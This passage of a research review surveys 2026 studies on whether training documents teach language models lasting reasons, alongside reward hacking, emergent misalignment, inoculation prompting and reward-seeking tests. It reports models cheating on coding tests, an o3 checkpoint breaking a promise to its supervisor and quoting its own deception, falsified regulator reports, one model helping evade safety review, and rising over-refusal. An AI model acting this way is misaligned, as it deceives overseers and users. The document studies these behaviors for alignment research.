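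Jagadeesh and colleagues instead measure whether a character is "entrenched", meaning that it shows up across many situations and resists attempts to dislodge it. By that measure, training with their scores achieved what people would call internalization in a child. Betley (2026) gives a reason for doubt in *RL creates split personas*, an essay without new experiments. Suppose that some coding tasks in training reward cheating. The model could learn that cheating is fine, or that it is fine in tasks like these. Training on other tasks cancels the general lesson but leaves much of the narrow one. The model may then be honest in conversation and cheat in long coding jobs, because it can score well without having one consistent character.

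The transfer from health to coding shows that a model can learn a general lesson from scores alone, at least when scores in one domain consistently favor good conduct. But that lesson may differ from the one its graders intended. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it bases its conduct on what it believes its grader rewards. A payroll assistant could score 0.75 because it cares about the people who rely on its reports or because it has a good idea of what graders like, and either trait could carry over from medicine to code. Scores can favor caring about people only when the two traits lead to different replies and the grader can tell which reply is honest.

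## Experiments that set taught reasons against later training

Graders make mistakes, so scores and examples will sometimes conflict with the reasons a developer has taught a model. In 2026, several teams taught models a lesson through documents and then gave them further training that was ambiguous about the lesson, did not address it or contradicted it.

### The charter and the cheapest crew

Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow a charter, which never mentions cost. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, holds any specialty the voyage requires and has completed fewer than three voyages that week. The qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year has priority, and further rules settle ties. A clerk can instead ignore the charter and pick the cheapest crew.

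The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents about clerks who follow the charter, another on documents about clerks who maximize profit, and a third on unrelated text. All three copies then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. Each answer was a single line naming the crew, so the examples favored neither motive. In another version, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the two motives led to different crews and the clerk followed one of them.

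The table shows how often the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, chose the charter's crew in new cases where a different crew was cheaper.

| Documents | All examples fit both motives | 2% favor the cheapest crew | 2% favor the charter's crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the examples fit both motives, the documents largely determined which one the model learned. This repeats the cheese result from "Model Spec Midtraining" in a much larger model. But 164 examples that favored the cheapest crew reduced charter-following from 90% to 13%, not far above the 5% for the copy that had not been trained on documents about the charter. The effect of the documents about profit lasted better, and the copy trained on them still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time after 164 examples against it. In the smaller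 models, neither set of documents made much difference once the examples favored one motive.

The 164 examples also made the model sensitive to price. It had previously followed the charter no matter how much more the charter's crew cost, but after training on the examples, it followed the charter less often as the price difference grew.

The 2% figure may make the model seem more easily swayed than it is. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives, so every example that could distinguish them favored profit. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that its trainers want it to follow the charter, and expects trainers of either kind to depart from their own motive in one out of ten cases where the two motives conflict. Each example in which the clerk picks the cheaper crew then multiplies the odds in favor of profit by 0.9/0.1 = 9. After four such examples, the odds favor profit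 by $9^4/1000$, or about 6.6 to 1. A learner that treats examples as evidence of what its trainers want would have switched long before the 164th.

The result from another mixture is harder to explain this way. In that mixture, 80% of the examples fit both motives, 10% favored the charter and 10% favored profit. The examples that favored one motive canceled out, so a learner that read the examples as a signal would have had no reason to abandon what the documents taught it. Baines and colleagues found that this mixture also removed most of the documents' effect.

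The model's conversation doesn't suggest a change of mind either. The copies trained with and without the 164 examples knew the charter's rules about equally well. When the researchers asked how to choose between two equally qualified nurses, both copies sometimes applied the charter's rules for crews. Both also said they preferred rules to profit about equally often. An employee who had concluded that her boss only cared about profit would probably say so. The 164 examples seem to have changed what the model did in one kind of task but not what it said about the charter.

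The charter is a rather weak test of moral reasons. It is a procedure for sharing out work, and the sample documents that Baines and colleagues print mostly praise exact compliance with it. One sample does give a reason, which is that if clerks could consider factors outside the rules, no auditor could prove that an assignment wasn't arbitrary. A model might retain a rule better if the documents explained whom the rule protects, but this experiment can't show that.

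### Rules that no example demonstrated

A developer can't demonstrate every rule, so documents would be especially useful if they could teach the rules missing from the examples. To test this, Baines and colleagues gave the model only examples that followed the charter, but left out examples of two of its seven rules for choosing a crew: the limit of three voyages a week and the priority for crews with more deferrals that quarter. The documents covered all seven rules.

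Even the copies trained on unrelated text learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. On the two rules missing from the examples, the charter documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for the smaller Gemma 3 27B. So the models learned something from the documents that they did not learn from the examples, but they still broke these two rules about half the time or more.

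Much of what the documents taught may also have come from demonstrations inside them. About half of the charter documents worked through particular assignments, and the rest described the rules in general terms. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with the same amount of description, the gains shrank in both models. They also removed the worked cases for all seven rules in a test on a model with 12 billion weights, using examples that fit both motives. In that test, the full set of documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, but description alone raised it only to 37%.

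This complicates the case for teaching reasons. The stories that Kutasov and colleagues used to convey reasons also showed an AI making decisions, so part of their effect may have come from the AI's conduct. Someone explaining a rule usually gives an example too, but expects the listener to be able to apply the explanation to other cases.

In a second experiment, the documents described "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". The training examples demonstrated four of its unusual rules and omitted four others. As training went on, the models followed the omitted rules less often, which surprised the researchers. The examples didn't contradict those rules, but they may have taught the models that a correct Python 4 program looks like the ones they had just seen.

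### Scores in place of examples

Baines and colleagues also replaced the examples with reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own assignments and scored well if it chose the crew that fit both motives. In a version without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points, and models with and without them ended up preferring the cheapest crew.

These scores could not have favored profit directly, since both motives earned the same. But scores strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. Before this training, even the copy that had learned from the charter documents chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's (32% of decisions versus 26%). Reinforcement learning may have strengthened that existing preference.

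When the researchers let the model reason before it answered, the documents helped moderately at first, and reinforcement learning then reduced their effect a little. The model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have learned from the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

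### Stories about good and bad AIs

OpenAI saw a similar loss after training unrelated to the lesson. It was following up *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a more hopeful study of whether a model's conduct depends on what it has read about AIs.

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text. For one model, they added generated articles and stories, making up about 1% of the training text, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, behaves well and explains why it rejected the alternative. They tested the models on thousands of short scenarios, each offering a good and a bad action. The model trained on unmodified web text chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents did so 9% of the time. On scenarios for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rates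 were 40% and 6%. Removing most of the text about AI from pretraining helped much less.

The improvement also survived ordinary fine-tuning on conversations and preferences. With a prompt that encouraged good behavior, the model without the added documents chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with them. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining produced most of the effect and took much less compute. However, these were small models choosing between two written options, and the later training included neither reasoning nor reinforcement learning.

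OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, added both. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about bad AIs and gave a third copy none. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and related questions.

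On scenarios like those in the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs mostly did as well as the one trained on documents about good AIs, and both did at least as well as the copy without documents. On a benchmark that measures concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did best. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three copies scored about the same on average.

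Tice and colleagues had already found a hint of this. Training on documents about bad AIs made their model behave worse at first, but after fine-tuning it chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model did.

The documents about bad AIs also gave reasons, explaining why the AI had avoided the *better* option. If a model adopted the reasons it read, its conduct should have become worse. It might instead have taken the documents as cautionary tales, as many people would. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient to the model, which helps it learn good conduct more efficiently from later training. If so, the topic of the documents matters more than the quality of their reasons.

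The choice of documents limits this evidence against teaching reasons. OpenAI used only fictional scenarios, about 340 million tokens of them, and no documents that set out a developer's principles. It also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Both Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues got their best results when they combined documents with examples of good conduct, but OpenAI gave its models no such examples.

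### How bad behavior spreads

Training on other subjects can also contradict a lesson about honesty. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model that learns to write insecure code without telling the user may go on to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. This was the first known case of emergent misalignment. Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking can have the same effect. If graders reward a payroll assistant for inventing test results, the assistant might also deceive people about other things.

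Inoculation prompting is a way to limit the spread. During training, the developer adds an instruction to the prompt that makes the bad act acceptable in this setting, such as telling the assistant it may cheat on the tests. The developer rewards the same behavior as before and removes the instruction after training.

The instruction may produce part of the effect by leaving less for training to change. On the scale of $d$ used for the payroll assistant, raising the probability of cheating from 1% to 99% means raising $d$ by 9.2. If the instruction alone raises the probability to 90%, training has to raise $d$ by only 2.4. Smaller changes to the weights should have smaller side effects.

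The instruction also changes what the cheating means. Someone who bluffs at poker isn't practicing dishonesty, because the players have all agreed to it. Likewise, a model that cheats with permission might learn to cheat when allowed, while one that cheats against its instructions might learn to be the kind of assistant that cheats. If so, a model can learn different lessons from the same score, depending on how it interprets the act. Similarly, human participants in a study by Radkani and colleagues drew different conclusions from the same punishment.

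Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the Anthropic experiments with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their models reliably learned to cheat but did not consistently become broadly misaligned. In one small model, the researchers compared six instructions, ranging from a request to cheat to a warning against it, and found no clear benefit from permitting cheating. On two tests, the worst behavior came from models trained with inoculation prompts. However, the researchers trained only one model with each instruction, and they used a setting that they later found tends to produce less emergent misalignment, so there may have been little misalignment for the prompts to prevent.

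### The same permission, taught beforehand

A developer can use an inoculation prompt only in training that they control and know to be flawed. Teaching the model the same thing in advance would be more convenient. There was some reason to expect this to work, because Anthropic had reported in 2025 that documents that merely discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack can increase or decrease how often it does so.

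Jose and Stastny (2026) compared the two approaches in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it eventually cheated nearly every time, and it also behaved worse on unrelated tests of deception, harmful cooperation and resistance to oversight. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well on the unrelated tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

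In the other approach, the researchers trained the model beforehand on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens. The documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model seemed to adopt this view. It expressed the view when asked directly, applied it to related tasks, defended it in debates and judged its own cheating more favorably than the original model did.

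The model that had read the documents then learned to cheat, without an inoculation prompt, and became more misaligned than a model that had never read them. The researchers averaged ten measures of misconduct into one score. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With so few runs, the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear, because the ranges don't overlap and the documents made all ten measures worse.

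Some of the difference was there before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone had made it behave worse on one of the tests. The result held when Jose and Stastny left that test out. They suspect that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misconduct that the model had learned in pretraining, even though the documents argued against it.

The documents also made the model start cheating sooner. They didn't help, which suggests that an inoculation prompt does more than leave less for training to change. If that were all it did, the documents would probably have helped for the same reason.

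One possible explanation is that the prompt tells the model that cheating is allowed in the current task, whereas the documents describe cheating as useful in general. The model would still have to recognize that the documents apply to its task. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the particular cheats in their environment might have worked better.

Another possible cause is that they started from a model that had already learned to be an assistant. According to *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), training such a model on synthetic documents makes its preferences less coherent, which can distort later tests of its motives. Developers who use midtraining avoid this by adding the documents earlier. But Tice and colleagues added theirs during pretraining and also failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Their documents, however, were about good conduct and did not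 excuse any particular cheat.

### New associations and old ones

To check whether their documents could affect later learning at all, Jose and Stastny wrote another set describing AIs that reward hack as preferring consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Learning to cheat did not make the original model's answers noticeably more consequentialist. Once the model had trained on these documents, learning to cheat made it give many more consequentialist answers. The documents alone did not have this effect.

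So the documents could create a new association that determined how later training generalized, but they did not remove an old one. The cheese experiment fits this pattern, since models have no firm prior association between cream cheese and affordability. Jose and Stastny note that the distinction is a simplification, because the documents that failed were also meant to create a new association, between reward hacking and helpfulness.

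In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used a new association in place of an inoculation prompt. They added a made-up token to a model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents that defined the token as a quarantine mode, in which AIs may misbehave so that researchers can study their failures, and outside of which they behave normally. They then trained the model to give risky medical, financial and sports advice, always with the new token in the prompt, and tested it without the token.

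The model gave risky advice in 21% of new cases and misbehaved 17% of the time on broader tests. A model trained with the same prompts but without the documents had rates of 49% and 41%. The prompt had no protective effect until the documents gave the token a meaning. This is one of the better demonstrations that the content of explanatory documents can change what a model learns from later training.

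The result also depended on details that should matter little to a reader who understood the documents. The method worked best with 300 million tokens of documents and less well with six times as many. It was ineffective in a smaller model and had mixed effects in a larger one. Documents on harmless topics, such as an AI that relates everything to baking while in the special mode, provided much of the protection on the broader tests. Overall, the method did no better than an ordinary inoculation prompt.

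The model also misbehaved outside the special mode. A prompt that merely mentioned a "simulation mode" raised misbehavior on the broader tests from 17% to 33%. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, O'Brien and colleagues found that a prompt telling the model it was *not* in the special mode often still led it to misbehave. A listener who had understood the permission would have known that it didn't apply. The model seems to have learned partly what the token meant and partly just that bad behavior follows it.

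### Rewards for breaking the rules

Khursheed and colleagues took their three versions of gpt-oss-20b, which had learned the same rules with different reasons or with none, and rewarded them for breaking those rules. One kind of training rewarded harmful answers to requests disguised in a certain way, and another used coding environments where the model could earn a high score by cheating.

The constitution slowed the effect of the first kind of training but did not stop it. Halfway through, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of disguised requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the rates were about the same. A model taught the constitution without its rule against harm was slowed about as much, so the delay can't be attributed to that rule or the reason for it. All the models trained in the coding environments also learned to cheat.

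The models retained their rules during this training, but the rewards taught them to reinterpret the rules to suit answers they were going to give anyway. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution argued that the rules did not apply, for instance because a weapon was only a small one. The original model, trained with the same rewards, argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers.

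Li and colleagues found that reasons make this kind of reinterpretation much rarer. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the model given American interests as its reason explained the rules away as often as the others did. But if a rule against harm exists to protect America's reputation, a model can easily satisfy it by concluding that a particular answer won't damage that reputation. A reason about the people who might get hurt would leave less room for excuses, but Khursheed and colleagues did not test one.

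Part of the lesson persisted in behavior that the later training didn't reward. After learning to cheat on code, the models with a constitution still cheated only about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks. After the training on disguised requests, the original model lied more on a test of honesty, while the others lied hardly any more than before.

### How these results fit with the better ones

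Khursheed and colleagues suggest that the constitutional documents in *Teaching Claude Why* may have had a lasting effect because later training rewarded similar behavior. The results of Baines and colleagues partly support this. Their documents had a large effect when the examples were compatible with the charter and a small one when a few examples were not. But reinforcement learning weakened the charter's effect without contradicting the charter, and OpenAI's reasoning training had much the same effect on Tice and colleagues' documents. Compatible training therefore doesn't guarantee that a lesson will last, though the lesson probably lasts better if later training rewards it.

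The distinction between new and old associations also explains some of the differences. It is fairly good news for a developer who wants honest test reports, because pretraining text already connects honesty with good character and false reports with harm. Documents about why honesty matters would strengthen those connections, whereas Jose and Stastny's documents had to work against existing associations. But the distinction doesn't explain why 164 examples were enough to override the charter, which was invented and had no earlier associations to overcome. Perhaps picking the cheapest option was already familiar.

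How closely the test resembles the documents also matters. The differences OpenAI found were clearest on questions like those in the documents and disappeared when the model was tested as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues did see improvement in agents, but they used a different model, more varied texts and careful rewriting, and nobody has tested which of these explains the different result.

Defenders of teaching through documents can fairly object that outside researchers work with less data and cruder methods than the companies. Baines and colleagues acknowledge this, and Jose and Stastny call scale the biggest limitation of their study. But more text of the same kind is unlikely to be enough. When Baines and colleagues increased the charter documents from 190 million tokens to a billion, the share of decisions that followed the charter after training on the 164 conflicting examples rose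 only from 13% to 17%. A developer with the same problem would have gained far more by finding and removing those examples. For the payroll assistant, that means checking the scores of graders who never opened the log.

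## Tests of whether a model acts on the reasons it states

A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it acts as it does, as shown by the model that endorsed the charter and then picked the cheapest crew. A model can learn moral reasons from its pretraining text and from later training on thoughtful answers to ethical questions, and repeat them without ever acting on them.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) rated 13 models' justifications for their choices in moral dilemmas on a six-stage scale of moral development. At the top two stages, people appeal to general principles. Few people reason mainly at those stages, but the models' justifications were overwhelmingly rated there, regardless of model size or prompt. In some models, the justifications did not match the actions they chose. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that alignment training taught the models the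 language of mature moral reasoning, but its evidence for that cause is only correlational.

Models' descriptions of their own general character aren't much more reliable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that these descriptions barely tracked people's ratings of the models' behavior. On one trait close to helpfulness, the descriptions correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same answers, so relying on AI judges alone would have misled a developer. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). An assistant that says it reports test results honestly may therefore mostly be describing AI assistants in general.

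### Changing the facts behind a reason

Suppose the payroll assistant admits that it has not run the tests, and explains that people will be paid the wrong amount if the user relies on an untested program. A second assistant gives the same explanation but is honest only because it expects a grader to read the log. More questions may never reveal the difference, but a researcher can change the facts and see whether each assistant behaves differently.

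One test is to remove the user's reliance, for instance by having her say that she will delete the program tonight. A decent engineer would still tell her the truth, having more than one reason to be honest, but should take less trouble over it. If the release is an hour away, the engineer should put the warning first and offer to run the tests, whereas half a sentence is enough for a program nobody will use. A more revealing test changes something that should be irrelevant if the stated reason is the real one, such as whether anyone reads the log.

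Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of experiment. Their system, CHIVE, has one model look for unexpected behavior in another model's answers, edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measure how often the behavior occurs after each edit. For example, Gemma-3-27B kept misstating the range of numbers that a short function could return. When the investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused most of the mistakes.

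In another case, a model helped an employee covertly get around safety review and legal oversight. CHIVE traced this to an instruction in the prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold". An instruction to be honest is a reason not to help someone hide something, so this one evidently influenced the model in some way other than as a reason.

CHIVE measures which features of a prompt change a model's behavior. This is evidence about the model's motives, but the same edit to a prompt can change behavior for different reasons. If an assistant starts fabricating results when the prompt says nobody will read the log, it may have cared only about the grader. Or it may have taken the odd remark as a sign that it was being tested, or as permission.

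### Contrasting beliefs about the grader

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They measure reward-seeking, meaning how far a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Their method changes a model's beliefs through training instead of through the prompt, because they had found prompts unreliable for this measurement. For example, one model that read in a prompt about a conflict between a grader and users decided to side with the users because it thought graders would reward that.

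The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning on two copies of the same model. One copy learned from articles, memos and similar texts that OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. The second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed an AI acting on it, so a model couldn't simply imitate them. If $f$ is a style, $G$ the grader and $D$ the other party, the measure is

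$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$

where $R$ is how often a copy uses style $f$, and $\neg f$ is the opposite style. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers added the second party to address a problem in their early experiments, where a model that learned only that the grader liked a style might infer that users liked it too and adopt it for their sake. The model can't please both parties when they want opposite things.

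The researchers chose style options with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, so that a model would have no other strong reason to prefer one. They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

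#### Promises kept for the grader's sake

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. They trained 36 versions of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties and every style. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from earlier to later checkpoints. The gaps between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have widened all the gaps.

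A further experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
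|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap was about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one, on the scale of $d$ used for the payroll assistant. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

The 9% result is at least as worrying as the 87% result, because someone who tested only that copy would think training had produced an honest model. It kept its promise 91% of the time even though it had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint sometimes stated its choice explicitly in its written reasoning. In one transcript, it recalled that leadership treats deception as a serious failure, predicted that the grader would fail an honest answer, and decided to promise and then use the tool anyway. It wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor."

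Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two models to pass coding tasks by altering the tests. On one style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. The documents didn't mention these cheats, so the models had apparently learned something broader than a few tricks.

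Of the tests discussed here, this one comes closest to measuring a model's motive, but the motive it measures is the wish to satisfy a grader. A small gap would not show that a model cares about honesty, because the gap is zero both for a model that keeps its promise whatever the grader wants and for one that always breaks it. Even if the model rarely broke its promise under either set of documents, that would not show whether it cared about the supervisor or had just formed a habit.

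The trend also comes from a single training run, and it was weaker on some tasks than on others. These numbers don't apply to the released o3, which went through further training. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found no gap in a new model, they couldn't be sure whether the model was indifferent to the grader or hadn't absorbed the beliefs.

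The design does not rely on what a model says about itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a blog post about the study, points out that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

### Explanations that keep up with behavior

A developer might try to train a model directly to describe itself more reliably. But the training also changes the model, so the model may learn to describe its former self. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this doesn't have to happen.

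They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to answer a question $q$ about itself, namely how its answer would change if the hint were removed. The correct explanation $e$ came from the recorded behavior of the original model. The training loss had two parts:

$-\log \pi_\theta(e \mid q) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$

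The first part of the loss trains the model to give the explanation, and the second keeps its ordinary answers close to the original model's. The answers still drifted somewhat. Where the old and new behavior required different explanations, the model's explanation fit its new behavior 79% of the time, although all of its training explanations described the old behavior. The same tendency appeared when the model judged people's conduct in Reddit stories (82%) and when it refused requests (63%). The tendency disappeared when the researchers removed the second part of the loss and let the answers drift freely.

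The explanations also tracked behavior the model learned from other training. Guo and colleagues invented nonsense questions and trained the model to answer some of them, but trained it to explain only its answers to ordinary questions. Its explanations were 90.5% accurate for the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% accurate for new ones, where it had learned neither answers nor explanations.

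That last figure needs careful interpretation because the new questions had no right answers and the model tended to follow any hint, so it could often guess that removing the hint would change its answer. But it also had to name the nearly random answer it would give instead, which a model that had not trained on any nonsense questions couldn't do.

An experiment on the model's internal activity supports the idea that its explanations depend on the behavior they describe. The researchers copied activity from one prompt into the processing of another and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model whose behavior had drifted freely.

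Karvonen and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behavior, and both improved greatly, even on new kinds of prompts. But when they trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same data about Qwen's behavior, Llama predicted that behavior just as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. These models seem to have learned about themselves as an outside observer would. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model explained itself better than a fresh copy of the original model that had trained on its explanations. Karvonen and colleagues used far more varied behavior, and suggest that any advantage of self-knowledge may be fragile or may need more training data to appear.

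Both studies measure how accurately a model describes its own behavior. Guo and colleagues also trained a model on empathetic conversations of a kind known to make models more sycophantic, and its explanations changed to match its behavior. Such explanations could correctly warn a developer that the model now gives in to hints more often, but the model would still give in to them.

### Making explanations and behavior agree

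In *Introspective Coupling*, the explanation follows the behavior. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, also trained models in the other direction, so that behavior follows the explanation. A model states a rule $e$ for how it handles some kind of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination. Separately, without seeing the rule, it answers a request $x$ of that kind with a reply $y$. Several AI judges with different ethical outlooks score how well the reply fits the rule. If $\phi$ is their average score, training follows the average of

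$\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e \mid q)\right)\, \phi(e, y)$

where $q$ is the question that asks for the rule. The first term changes the behavior and the second changes the stated rule. The researchers can use either alone or combine them.

When the researchers trained only the rules of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rules became more informative. Another model read each rule and wrote requests that Llama should refuse if the rule was accurate. Llama refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% afterward. When they trained only the behavior, Llama's failure rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%, but its refusal rate on ordinary harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

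Self-CTRL measures and trains consistency, which a model can achieve without behaving better. For example, a payroll assistant that claims to be honest but invents test results could become consistent by admitting that it sometimes invents them. The admission would be useful to its developer, but the assistant would still mislead users. Pres and colleagues' models also tended to settle on rules such as "be safe", which are consistent with almost any reply. A model that says it refuses everything, and does, would score well too. The researchers had to add other rewards and ask for specific rules to prevent this.

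Behavior training looks more like a person trying to live up to her principles, but it rewards the model for matching the rule, whatever leads it to do so. Pres and colleagues also trained a comparison model whose judges scored each reply without seeing any stated rule. Another model could predict the comparison model's refusals from its rules slightly better than it could for the behavior-trained model. The stated rule may therefore have contributed little to that result.

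### Looking for reasons inside the model

If neither a model's words nor its consistency can show why it acts as it does, researchers might look at its internal activity, the numbers it computes to produce each token. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for studying this activity. One answers questions about it, another describes it in ordinary language, and the third breaks it down into labeled features.

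Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript from another model and estimated how likely a certain edit to the prompt was to change that model's behavior. In some runs, Opus could also use one of the tools. The score below is the chance that Opus gives a higher probability to an edit that changes the behavior than to one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What Opus could use | Score for predictions about Gemma-3-27B |
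|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and question-answering tool | 0.810 |
| Transcript and descriptions in ordinary language | 0.808 |
| Transcript and labeled features | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. Results were similar with a different target model and with GPT-5.5 making the predictions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with two of the tools. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but hardly ever included a statement that one caused the other. The tool that gives plain-language descriptions produced such a statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

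In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what this means for Anthropic's safety reports. In one report, Anthropic wrote that a model had viewed getting around a permission as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the act as illegitimate, and a description of its internal activity doesn't show that. They conclude that such causal claims are only suggestive until someone tests them experimentally. But most of CHIVE's cases are simple mistakes, and the tools may work better on more sophisticated behavior, such as an attempt to fool a grader.

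#### Predicting which values spread together

Internal activity was more useful in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, where the question was how training on one value changes a model's adherence to others. Liu and colleagues took 66 values from Claude's constitution and trained copies of four base models on single values. They then tested the copies in situations where two values conflicted. If a model followed a value in a share $a$ of cases before training and $a'$ afterward, an improvement counted as

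$(a' - a)/(1 - a)$

If training on consideration for others raised honest choices from 60% to 80%, it closed half of the remaining gap to 100%, for a score of 0.5.

The researchers tried to predict these effects before training. The best methods compared a model's internal activity on replies that supported a value with its activity on replies that opposed it. If two values produced similar differences, training on one tended to strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation for this kind of method was about 0.89. Comparing the values' written descriptions instead gave a correlation of only 0.05.

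This bears on whether training conveys a developer's intended message. Two values can have similar descriptions in a constitution but quite different effects in training. The comparison of descriptions was crude, though, because it used a separate, general-purpose language tool, and the trained models might have grouped the same descriptions differently.

Liu and colleagues' method predicts how a model's behavior will generalize, but it doesn't measure self-description, consistency or motive. Even if it correctly predicted that training on consideration would make the payroll assistant more honest, that wouldn't show whether the assistant had come to care about the people waiting to be paid or had learned to imitate a considerate character.

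### Knowing a reason and being moved by it

A model can describe its behavior correctly and still be wrong about why it behaves that way. An assistant might say, "I tell users when tests have not run, because they rely on me." Its record can confirm that it does this, and training on accurate self-descriptions can make such reports more reliable. But the reason it gives is a claim about what it would do if, for example, users did not rely on it, and a model that learned from its record in ordinary cases could easily get that wrong.

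A model may describe its motives accurately and judge correctly how it ought to act, yet still not be moved by a moral reason. It might truthfully say, "I am honest when I expect someone to read the log," and then explain well why it ought to be honest at other times too. Similarly, a person may know that she gives to charity only when friends are watching and sincerely think that this is a poor reason to give. This awareness could help her change, but it isn't enough by itself. The late o3 checkpoint recognized its own deception and knew that leadership objected to it, but continued to deceive.

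Stating a moral reason before acting can make some difference to what a model does. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), models under pressure sometimes acted against their own moral judgment. Asking them to think first about what was at stake brought their choices closer to that judgment than an equally long task without moral content did. Violations were about 72% as common as after the other task in OLMo-3, and about 30% as common in Llama-3.1. In OLMo-3, naming the moral norm accounted for roughly a third of the effect, though this estimate is very uncertain.

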